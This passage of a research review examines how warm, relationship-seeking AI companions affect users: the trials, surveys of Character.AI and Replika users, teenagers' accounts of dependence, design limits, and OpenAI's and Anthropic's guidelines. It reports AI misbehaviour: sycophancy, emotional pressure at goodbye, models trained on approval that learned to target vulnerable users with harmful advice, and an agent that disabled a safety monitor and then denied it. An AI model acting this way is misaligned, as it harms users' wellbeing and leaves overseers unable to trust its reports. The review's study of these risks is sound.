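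The main trial began with 2,028 British adults chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. They talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to either emotional and personal topics or debates about government policy, and to an AI with or without memory of earlier chats.

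A second trial gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. It used the same random assignments, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons within each trial are much stronger evidence than comparisons between them.

### Fading appeal and growing attachment

Most of the results compare the two warm settings (+0.5 and +1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). The differences below are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

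| What the researchers measured | Warm AI compared with cold AI | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No reliable difference | No reliable change |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 | The benefit of the warm AI declined |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer settings |
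| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer settings |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

The warm AI became less appealing over time, while people slowly grew to like the cold one. Developers who train on ratings from brief interactions would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm AI a month later.

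Attachment increased. People became sadder when each week's conversations ended, even as they felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking", the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting", the desire to continue it. The two can also separate in addiction, when someone keeps seeking a drug or a bet that gives them less and less pleasure.

Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. Some of the increase may therefore be due more to the study ending than to a steadily growing bond.

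Participants' behaviour provided further evidence of attachment. At the end, they learned that the servers would shut down and could either finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye. Their pay was the same either way, yet 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm AI but also fairly common with the coldest one, where 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt more negative toward the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings. People can say goodbye out of affection, but also out of courtesy or as a last attempt to get a friendly reply.

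#### The peak at moderate warmth

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at a warmth level of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that strong displays of emotion and claims of lived experience from a machine put people off.

Ordinary assistants may already be fairly close to the peak in attachment. The researchers had a language model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and the scores for relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of about +0.28. If companies adjust warmth to maximise engagement, they may stop at the level that produces the most attachment, without building a companion that seems obviously excessive.

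The AI was also more sycophantic at warmer settings. In tests over a slightly wider range of warmth than the trials used, sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Participants who became attached to the warm AI may have been responding partly to its agreement, so the trials can't show how a warm companion that sometimes disagreed would affect users.

### No gain in emotional or social health

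The researchers combined standard questionnaires into an emotional health score, which covered general wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and a social health score, which covered loneliness and contact with friends and family. After a month, people who had used the warm AI scored no better on either than those who had used the cold one. The estimated differences were 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, with little uncertainty around either, so a large average benefit from warmth over this period is unlikely.

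After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

That result doesn't necessarily mean emotional conversations did harm, because the emotional group had about the same emotional health as people in the single-session trial, while the policy group's was better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could spend on something more useful. But this explanation depends on comparing two trials, and people weren't randomly assigned between them. Debating government policy with a chatbot seems unlikely to improve emotional health, so some other difference between the trials may explain the policy group's better result.

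Emotional topics also increased reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for warmth. The gap between topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of this is unsurprising. Reliance was measured by asking people whether they had acted on the AI's advice or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions, and a debate about transport policy gives them little personal advice to act on.

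The trial provides strong evidence that making an AI warmer didn't improve people's health over four weeks. It provides weaker evidence about whether daily AI conversations helped or harmed them overall, because it didn't randomly assign a group to go without AI.

### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide very different experiences, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell. Liking combined people's daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was. Wanting was their weekly rating of how sad they were that the conversations had finished.

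| Pattern | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing engagement | Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Dependency profile | Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Growing disengagement | Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Healthy satiation | Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The dependency profile was more common with the warm AI. The researchers estimated the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine, at 23. This means that if 23 people used the warm AI instead of the cold one, about one more of them would show the dependency profile. That is a difference of 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the study's other figures, it implies that roughly 25% of people with the warm AI had the profile, compared with 21% of people with the cold one.

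The number fell to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm AI and people who discussed politics with a cold one. That is a difference of about 9 percentage points, or roughly 27% against 18%. Discussing emotional topics with a warm AI is closer to how people use a companion, but this comparison changes both the topic and the AI's manner.

These estimates compare one AI with another that was deliberately made colder. They don't measure how many more people would develop the profile if they went from using no companion to using one, or from an ordinary assistant to a warm companion.

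The profile also records only the direction of two trends, so it doesn't diagnose dependence. Someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 out of 100 while their enjoyment slipped slightly could fit it, even with no difficulty stopping and no problems at work or with friends. The wanting trend is based on one question asked four times, the last time just as everyone was losing access. The finding is better read as an early warning than as an estimate of addiction.

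### Why the results on memory are only partly reassuring

For half the participants, the researchers added summaries of earlier chats to the text the AI received. The summaries covered facts about the person, their preferences and emotions, and advice the AI had already given. These participants rated the AI's memory of previous conversations at 83.6 on a 100-point scale, compared with 33.0 in the group without summaries.

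Memory had no clear effect on most outcomes. It didn't reliably make the AI more engaging or change people's emotional or social health, though it did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious. Real memory may have mattered less with the warm AI, because people thought it was more personalised even when it remembered nothing.

This is good evidence that adding notes to a fixed model doesn't necessarily make people attached within a month. But it doesn't show the same for companions that learn from users' feedback. The model in the trial didn't change, and nothing rewarded it for using its notes to get longer conversations or higher ratings. For example, if it had a note that a student was afraid of their father, it could mention the father, but it couldn't learn that doing so at bedtime kept the student online.

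Williams and colleagues simulated training that rewarded a model for users' approval, and the model learned to use notes about users to decide whom to encourage in harmful behaviour. The danger came from combining personal information with this reward. Kirk and colleagues tested personal information without the reward. A trial of both together would need to compare a fixed companion with one that keeps learning from its users, and include safeguards to stop the second from learning something harmful.

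### The OpenAI and MIT study

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a trial of similar length with ChatGPT, following 981 people for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

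The researchers detected no significant effects from the type of interaction or conversation they assigned. However, people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. This evidence is weaker because the researchers left the amount of use partly up to participants. Heavy use may have increased loneliness, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that using voice was associated with better emotional wellbeing after adjustment for how long people used it. That adjustment can mislead, because if an engaging voice encourages people to talk longer, and longer use is harmful, the estimated effect of voice leaves out that harm. The lack of a significant effect in the trial is a safer guide.

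Phang and colleagues also used automated classifiers to analyze more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without people reading them. Most users had fairly neutral or practical conversations, and a small number had a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Across the trial and the data from ordinary use, the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less social contact. An average over all users could therefore look reassuring even if a small group was doing badly.

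A survey of about 4,000 ChatGPT users included some of the heaviest users of its voice mode. Heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. Time spent with a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of attachment on its own.

### Companionship and self-disclosure

Telling another person something private usually brings people closer, and researchers have linked it to better wellbeing, but the same may not be true of telling an AI companion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and analysed 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of them (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026).

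Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". The researchers therefore measured companionship using people's stated main reason, their descriptions of the chatbot and their chats. On all three measures, companionship was associated with lower wellbeing.

The association also varied with how intensively people used chatbots and how willing they were to disclose personal matters. Adding the relevant coefficients gives the approximate change in wellbeing score for each increase of one standard deviation:

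| Main reason for using chatbots | With more intensive use | With more self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Anything else | +0.30 | +0.08 |

Among people who came mainly for companionship, those who disclosed more had lower wellbeing. But more intensive users in this group were no worse off than less intensive ones, while among everyone else, intensive use went with higher wellbeing. The finding that the gap between the two groups widened with use is therefore less alarming than it sounds on its own.

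These differences also depended on how the researchers classified people. They appeared only when the researchers used people's stated main reason for use, which placed about 133 participants in the companionship group. Neither difference was reliable when they used people's descriptions of the relationship instead.

The survey measured everything at a single point in time, so it can't show that disclosure lowered anyone's wellbeing. The content of the chats suggests another explanation, that people in trouble have more painful things to disclose. Emotional distress appeared in 60.8% of the conversations with high self-disclosure, and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) is stronger than this evidence supports.

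Zhang and colleagues also tested whether companions make up for a lack of friends. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more. But the researchers found no sign that using chatbots for companionship was linked to better wellbeing among isolated people than among others, and their analysis suggested that any such difference was small.

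### Reliance, overreliance and harm

It is easy to treat any affection for a companion as a symptom. Nguyen and colleagues offer a more careful vocabulary in a taxonomy from November 2026:

- Emotional reliance is the extent to which someone turns to an AI for emotional support and help in managing their feelings. It can be harmless or useful.
- Overreliance is reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy, for example when they let the AI make important judgements.
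- Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the AI. Distress that a person brings to the conversation doesn't count unless the interaction causes it or makes it worse.

A student who talks to a companion after most bad days is relying on it. If the student now has to ask the companion before deciding whether to call home, that suggests overreliance. If they then stop trusting their own judgement, or lose a friendship, they have been harmed.

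Nguyen and colleagues used these distinctions to label 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. They excluded conversations that were entirely fictional roleplay. They found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and evidence of harm in 10.5% (12 conversations).

The larger figure doesn't mean that almost two thirds of users were dependent, because it includes weak signs of dependence, such as sharing details of one's private life. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its life as a spy. Clearer signs were much rarer: only five conversations included a user saying they had no need to talk to others, and only one showed a user returning compulsively. Of all the user messages that the researchers labelled as showing any of these behaviours, 60.7% came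 from five conversations.

The harms also had different causes. One man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it responded by asking his name. He was angry and heartbroken that it hadn't listened. A woman felt sad that she was confiding in an AI because it seemed she had nobody else. Better replies might have helped the man, but they wouldn't have given the woman someone else to confide in.

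The study can't establish that overreliance leads to harm. Its categories of overreliance and harm also overlap. It counts "emotional dependence" as an overreliance behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, so some of the association comes from the definitions. Many of the donated histories were also too short to show a relationship developing. Among the 63 people whose messages had usable dates, half had histories covering less than about two and a half hours.

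### How dependence develops among teenagers

Teenagers' accounts better show how a source of comfort can become a problem. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had labelled as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels matched the researchers' reference labels, but nobody verified the writers' ages.

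In many accounts, people first turned to a chatbot because it was available when friends were asleep, and teenagers could use it without a parent's permission or an appointment. It also seemed safer to confide in because nobody was judging them. Some used it to prepare for life with other people. One practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

The same convenience could make other people seem disappointing, since they sometimes disagree, get tired or want to talk about themselves. One user wrote that the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations.

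Users could come to feel obligated to their chatbots. Some characters acted upset when users said they would be away. One user knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it. Reminding people that they are talking to an AI may therefore do little to prevent this kind of guilt.

In more serious accounts, using a companion crowded out other parts of life. One person used a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing the chatbot over studying for upcoming exams. A third still did well in difficult classes but without enjoying it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Good grades can hide this kind of dependence from parents and teachers.

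Some users came to fear losing access. One had a panic attack after finding the site down, and another kept renewing a subscription because losing the companion felt unbearable.

These examples come from different people, so they don't prove that dependence usually develops in this order. The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the collection can't show how common these experiences are. Teenagers who lose interest in a companion after a few weeks also have little reason to post about it.

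Namvarpour and colleagues think these relationships feel mutual because the chatbot answers what the user has just said, seems to share a past with them, and has a recognisable personality. Shared history seems more important here than in the British trial, where memory made little difference. This may be because four weeks of short, paid conversations didn't give people a history they cared about losing.

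### Who is most at risk?

People seem most at risk if they are already lonely, have few close relationships, use AI heavily, or turn to it in serious distress. In the data that Phang and colleagues analysed, people who started the trial lonelier had worse outcomes at the end. These groups overlap, and a single cause, such as depression or a recent move to a new city, may put a person in all of them.

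Teenagers may be especially vulnerable because they are still learning how to handle disagreement and intimacy, but the posts can't show this without an adult comparison group. The large trials of regular use, run by Kirk et al. and Fang et al., can't show it either, because they measured average effects in broad groups rather than following teenagers who had become attached.

People who did not seek a companion can also be at risk. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes Carnegie Mellon University research on attachments to general assistants, which can build gradually through repeated conversations. Many users move from practical tasks to emotional support within a few days.

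#### What causes what?

Loneliness and heavy use could reinforce each other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports on a study that followed people over time. It found initial evidence that lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this use might then have deepened their loneliness. But in one analysis, increased use didn't lead to lower social connection later. The researchers called their work exploratory and urged caution.

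The evidence from changes in what people write is equally mixed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combined an analysis of Replika users' Reddit posts with interviews. It found both benefits and harms, including more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts after people began using Replika. The study used statistical methods meant to isolate the app's effect, but people may start using a companion just as their lives are getting worse, and their earlier posts may not show this.

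Researchers also have little access to private conversations. According to Lindahl, the Carnegie Mellon team is studying court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and users. Court documents describe the worst cases in detail but can't show how often they occur. Simulations can reveal dangerous replies, but not whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier.

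The best way to settle the question would be to randomly assign people who want companionship to an AI companion, regular contact with another person, or neither. The Canadian student trial did something close to this, with journaling as the third option, but it lasted only two weeks. A better trial would need to run for months and check on participants after the companion was gone. It would also need a plan for those who became attached, since ending the study would mean taking the companion away.

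## Which design limits can keep adaptation in the user's interest?

No one has yet run a trial long enough to show how years of use affect people, but companies still have to decide what a companion may do. They could set limits at five points.

| Where the limit acts | Example | What it should prevent | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Score a reply by what the user thinks of it a week later | Tactics that win approval tonight and leave people worse off | Compare versions of the model from before and after training |
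| Conduct | No guilt when the user says goodbye | Emotional pressure | Read real or simulated conversations |
| Memory | Users can see, correct and delete notes about themselves | Lasting errors, and the use of weaknesses to sell or retain | Change one note and see which replies and offers change |
| Roles | Tell the user before moving from assistant to coach or therapist | Guidance that people didn't ask for and may trust too much | Run conversations that start with a task and drift |
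| Over time | Look for growing reliance across sessions, and point to other people | Dependence that no single reply reveals | Follow simulated and real users for months |

Rules of conduct are the easiest to check from outside, because a transcript usually shows whether the companion broke them. Checking the other four takes either access to the company's systems or a lot of time.

### Rewarding what people think later

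A developer could wait a week and then ask the student who failed the exam whether the conversation had helped. Ding and colleagues argue that agents should be judged by both the immediate benefit and what the person gains over time, and that engagement should not count as success. They point out that AI can improve a document and leave its author understanding it less.

Later feedback may not change which response the companion favors if it gets little weight. In an invented example, reassuring the student scores 0.9 tonight and 0.4 a week later, while helping with the first two sentences to the parents scores 0.6 tonight and 0.8 a week later. If the later score has weight *w* and tonight's has weight 1 − *w*, reassurance totals 0.9 − 0.5*w* and help totals 0.6 + 0.2*w*. Help scores higher only when *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

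Later outcomes are also noisy, since many things besides one conversation affect whether a student talks to their parents. Suppose one style of reply raises the chance from 50% to 55%. A developer would need about 1,600 students for each style to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The students who are doing worst may not answer the follow-up question. A companion that has flattered someone all week may also have changed how that person judges the companion.

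The evidence for this limit is indirect. The warm AI's appeal faded in the British trials, which is a good reason to ask users later, but none of the experiments described so far trained a companion on the later answers. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data is easier, but in simulations by Williams and colleagues it left subtler tactics in place.

### Rules for what a companion says

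Four prohibitions would cover much of what researchers have found in companion products. The examples here are invented.

| Rule | A reply that breaks it | A reply that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| No guilt at goodbye | "So you're just leaving me here?" | "Sleep well." |
| No claimed needs | "I fall apart when you don't write." | "Write whenever you like." |
| No claim to be the only one who understands | "Your parents will never get you the way I do." | "Would your sister know how to tell them?" |
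| No affection as a bargaining tool | "Stay, and I'll be nice again." | The same warmth whether the user stays or goes |

A companion can evidently let users say goodbye without pressuring them to stay. Flourish used no such pressure in 200 test conversations, although this doesn't prove that it had a rule against it. That result is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or 15,000 cases in a million goodbyes, so a company with many users needs a much larger test.

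In the farewell experiment, the tactic that kept people longest was "before you go, I want to say one more thing." It breaks none of these four rules. It doesn't express hurt or ask for care. A better rule on goodbyes would cover a reply's effect as well as its wording, by barring the companion from answering a goodbye with a new reason to stay unless the user may be in danger.

Claimed feelings are harder to regulate, because some users want them. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues describe a session at a 2025 AI safety workshop in which 13 researchers sorted the features that make people rely on chatbots into "keep", "not sure" and "turn off". The researchers flagged only a few as clear risks, notably human-like traits and sycophancy. Some wanted designers to curb these traits, while others thought users should be free to choose an emotionally responsive system.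 The group chose to keep cheap computing and larger context windows, which let a model take in more of a conversation at once.

Thirteen people's views at one workshop can't represent the field, but they suggest that a general ban on simulated emotion would be controversial even among people who worry about it. A narrower rule may be easier to defend. It would let a character be heartbroken in a story the user asked for, but not use that heartbreak to discourage the user from logging off, canceling a subscription or meeting a friend.

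### Limits on memory

If users can see and correct what a companion stores, they can stop one bad guess from shaping months of replies. To check that corrections last, a tester could enter a false detail, correct it, and see whether the old version returns a few days later. Some PAIR users found that their corrections didn't last, so PAIR might have done badly on such a test.

Deletion is harder to verify because a companion may have copied a note into a summary, tags, an activity log or a backup, and an outside provider may hold another copy. Removing the entry from the user's screen does not delete these copies. If the student deletes a note about being afraid of their father, a tester should check whether later replies still reflect that fear, as well as whether the note is gone from the list.

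Companies also need a limit on how they use the information they keep. Williams and colleagues' experiment with favourite colours suggests that deleting notes about loneliness wouldn't be enough. One answer is to block the program that times sales offers and notifications from accessing conversations or anything derived from them. An auditor could then inspect that program's inputs, which is much easier than working out why a language model produced a particular sentence.

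### Relic and Gumi

*Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes an unusually detailed attempt to build such limits into a companion. The companion, Gumi, is a character with its own background, routines and tastes. Relic, the software around it, controls what Gumi can remember, when it can write and what it can say.

Relic keeps the companion's memories apart from signs that the user may be at risk. A memory has to come from words the user has confirmed. In Verì's main example, a user writes that they are moving too fast and barely slept, and the system handles it like this:

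1. Gumi responds to the message, then asks whether it should remember those words and bring them up tomorrow.
2. If the user agrees, Relic stores the phrases with an expiry date and a count of how often Gumi has recalled them. It bars clinical labels such as "mania" and "relapse".
3. Before any follow-up, a program checks whether the user has paused the topic, whether it is a quiet hour and whether the note has expired. It may decide to send nothing.
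4. Gumi gets one attempt by default. If the user ignores it, the follow-up expires.

Users can also correct a memory. If Gumi describes a user as "accelerated" and they reply that they were just happy, Gumi has to use their version from then on. If they ask it to forget something, Relic blocks Gumi's access to the note but logs that it did so.

Signs of risk go to the researchers running the study. When Relic detects growing dependence, for example, it instructs Gumi to keep warmth within bounds, send fewer unprompted messages, avoid any suggestion of exclusivity, and not make the user feel guilty for being away, but it doesn't include the reason. According to Verì, Gumi should not tell people they are becoming dependent, partly because a companion that did so would start to act like a clinician.

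That separation protects people from amateur diagnosis, but the user may notice that the companion has become cooler without learning why, and has no way to dispute the judgement behind the change. This resembles the hidden influence that worries Susser and colleagues, even though its purpose is protective. Verì plans a screen on which users could inspect the memories stored about them, but it would leave out the risk signals.

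Relic also keeps a profile with room for 60 traits, including attachment anxiety, tolerance of distress and how the person comes to trust others. A company that wanted to exploit its users would find that information very useful. In a commercial version, the rule about who may use the profile would matter at least as much as the rules about Gumi's memory.

#### What Verì tested

Verì and one acquaintance tried the system for about a month in the summer of 2026, each talking to their own Gumi on Telegram. Verì rated its naturalness at 4.25 out of 5 on average, and the acquaintance rated it at 3.

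The pilot provides almost no evidence about the limits. Neither participant asked Gumi to correct or forget anything, and Verì didn't have them deliberately create, correct, pause or delete a memory. Verì recorded no dependency, romantic pressure or medical advice on the safety checklist, but nobody had tried to provoke any of these. The acquaintance answered only three of 14 check-in questions, which might mean the questions were a burden, though Verì draws no conclusion from it. No ethics committee reviewed the pilot. Verì also withheld from the acquaintance that one aim was to see whether Gumi seemed human.

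Two other tests involved no users. One ran 180 artificial scenarios with mock responses in place of a model's, so it tested the evaluation software and not how a companion behaves. The other collected 60 replies from two language models, and 18 of them failed a check for particular wording. An earlier version of the check had put the failure rate at 87% because it counted differences in punctuation as failures. Some replies came from a setup with Relic and others from setups without it, but Verì reports failures only by model, so we can't tell whether Relic made a difference.

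Parts of the running system also still bypass Relic's controls. Verì acknowledges all this, claims no evidence of safety, and counts only three of the seven kinds of evidence on the project's checklist as complete. The design is best treated as a good list of things to test.

### Announcing a change of role

A companion can switch from stabilising to clarifying without saying so, as a friend can, but it should tell the user when it changes role, because that affects what the user can reasonably expect. If a student asks for help with an email to a tutor and the assistant begins to interpret the student's relationship with their father, the student may assume it has a therapist's competence or duty of confidentiality.

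Ding and colleagues describe an older person who misses a dose of medicine. A reminder app can send another reminder, but the person may have forgotten, be confused, be having side effects, or have decided not to take it. An app that asks why takes on some of a caregiver's role, and one that tries to change the person's mind takes on more of it. The person should know about this change in the app's role and be able to refuse it.

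A companion can announce a change of role briefly: "I can stick to the email, or we can talk about what's going on at home. Which would you like?" Users often prompt the change themselves by moving to a new subject, but the companion shouldn't treat that as permission for everything the new role involves.

In one of Relic's tests, a user invites the companion, Gumi, to act as a clinician by asking whether their state is hypomania, a period of unusually high mood and energy. Gumi fails if it agrees, and passes if it declines to apply the label and offers to help write a note for someone qualified. This lets it help the user without taking on a clinician's role.

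Companies can also change a companion's role or manner from outside the conversation. Cheong and colleagues describe users mourning when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, including one who had called the older model "mom". They also cite OpenAI's finding that heavy users, unlike casual ones, wanted a consistent voice and personality. An unannounced change may therefore most affect the people who rely on the system most.

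Researchers could test a rule on role changes by starting conversations with an ordinary task, gradually adding personal trouble, and checking whether the system asks before it first offers coaching or therapy. None of the trials described so far compared announced with unannounced role changes, so the idea that an announcement would make people more careful about what they accept is still a guess.

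### Looking for dependence across sessions

A user could become dependent over a year of conversations even if every reply is acceptable. A companion that checks only the current message can't detect that someone now writes every night and no longer mentions friends.

OpenAI has begun to treat emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety problem. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* describes how clinicians helped the company define unhealthy attachment, and how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment to itself. The company reported fewer unsatisfactory replies after the same round of changes, which is encouraging. But this result measures only what ChatGPT wrote, and users may not act on a good reply that encourages them to see friends.

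A detector for dependence would also flag many users wrongly, because most users aren't dependent. Suppose 2% of users are, and that the detector flags 80% of them along with 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, it would flag 160 who are dependent and 490 who aren't, so about three out of four flags would be wrong.

With odds like these, a companion should respond to a flag in a way that does little harm if the flag is wrong, such as asking whether the user is happy with how much they talk. In Verì's pilot, a single sign of dependence would have suspended Gumi automatically. Nothing triggered the rule, but with the same odds it would mostly have cut off people who were fine. For those who weren't, suddenly losing a companion could be painful.

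A companion can use its memory in a lonely user's interest by suggesting a specific person to contact. "Your sister helped last time. Do you want to ring her before it gets late?" is more helpful than "Have you considered reaching out to your support network?", which leaves the user to work out alone whom to contact. The Canadian student trial suggests that human contact is the right aim, but the researchers in that trial supplied the other student, whereas a companion can only suggest someone.

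### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users can ask the model to argue for a particular view, but it shouldn't assume they want this just because it thinks they would like to hear that view.

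Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it. OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. Its solution is for GPT to point out things the user may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, and then let them decide. A companion might mention once that the user has cancelled on friends three times, and accept the answer.

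OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) committed the company not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left such commitments unchanged. They concern what people may use the models for, so they offer little guidance on details such as how GPT should answer a goodbye. OpenAI also clarified its principles on appropriate relational interactions with teenagers in August 2026.

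Two features of the revised Spec could weaken its protection of companion users. First, Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and OpenAI describes some of its new guidance on human agency as defaults. A developer might therefore be able to build a clingier companion on the same model. Second, according to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should work what it remembers into its replies silently or naturally where possible. This works well for a detail such as a user's vegetarian diet, but if GPT silently draws on its memory that a user is lonely, the user will find it harder to notice how that memory affects the reply.

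Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses and to influence them only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

Anthropic judges whether reliance on Claude is acceptable by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code, for example, may be happy never to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while helping them find other sources of it. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who does them good, not out of compulsion. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict and adjust it in many ways, but under Claude's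 constitution they can't turn it against their users' basic interests, including by having it manipulate them.

Neither document proves how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that OpenAI had disclosed a troubling case only a week before the revision, in which an agent took out a safety monitor and afterwards claimed it hadn't.

### Fixed rules or trained judgement?

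Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the latest revision may have widened the gap. OpenAI removed lines asking its model to love humanity and be curious, which it described as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake because loving humanity is not a matter of style. The companies differ in degree, since OpenAI also wants its model to use judgement in cases its instructions don't cover, and Anthropic also keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions.

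Suppose a user writes, "I should sleep, though there's not much to wake up for." A companion with a strict rule about goodbyes would wish them good night, while one with good judgement would ask what they meant.

A model that relies only on its own judgement could find a caring reason to keep almost anyone talking. The models that Williams and colleagues trained similarly justified harmful advice as a duty to the user.

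A rule with a narrow exception partly avoids both problems. The companion lets users end a conversation unless it sees a sign of danger, and it records each time it uses the exception. An auditor can read those cases if they are as rare as one goodbye in 200. If the rate is one in five, the companion is probably using the exception as an excuse to keep people talking.

Ordinary code can enforce some limits without relying on the model. It can cap the number of unprompted messages or keep a deleted note from reaching the model, even if the model gives persuasive reasons for doing otherwise. Choosing between relational modes still requires judgement, because code can't determine whether a question is kind or intrusive.

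Training that judgement requires difficult examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. A useful example might be a user who talks to a companion every evening, has thought about the habit, and sincerely prefers it to going out.

### Testing one message on two users

A tester can check whether a companion adapts in the user's interest by sending it the same message from two users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem. Suppose both write, "My sister's invited me to dinner, but I'd rather stay in and talk to you." According to the companion's stored notes, one user sees friends most weeks, while the other is new to the city and has nobody there but the sister.

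The replies shouldn't necessarily be the same, because the isolated user may need more help. The question is whether each difference serves that user. These results are invented:

| What the reply does | User with friends | Isolated user | Does the difference serve the isolated user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that going out can be hard | 30% | 70% | Probably, since it responds to a greater need |
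| Asks what is putting them off | 40% | 60% | Yes, if the companion uses the answer to help |
| Encourages them to go | 55% | 35% | No, because the dinner matters more to them |
| Says how much it wants them to stay | 10% | 22% | No, this takes advantage of their isolation |
| Recommends a therapist | 2% | 25% | Doubtful, since being new in a city isn't an illness |

This companion is gentler with the isolated user, but also more likely to keep them at home. A tester who measured only warmth would conclude that it treats the isolated user better.

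Models vary their answers, so one reply per user proves little. A tester needs about 200 replies to each user to have a good chance of detecting a behavior that rises from 10% to 20% of replies. The tester should decide beforehand which differences count, because with dozens of comparisons some will look significant by chance. Van der Velden's similar experiment has this weakness. Including a pair of users who differ in something irrelevant also helps, because it shows how much the replies vary anyway.

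Raters should first label what each reply does without seeing the notes, so that their expectations don't influence the labels. They then need the notes' information about the user to judge whether each reply serves that person. The tester could also show both replies to people who have been in the isolated user's position and ask which they would have wanted, both that evening and a month later.

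A pair like this catches targeting only if the notes contain the cue the model has learned to use. For example, a companion that had learned to exploit people who like red would pass if the notes didn't mention that preference. Testers could reduce this problem by starting with real notes from consenting users and changing one detail at a time.

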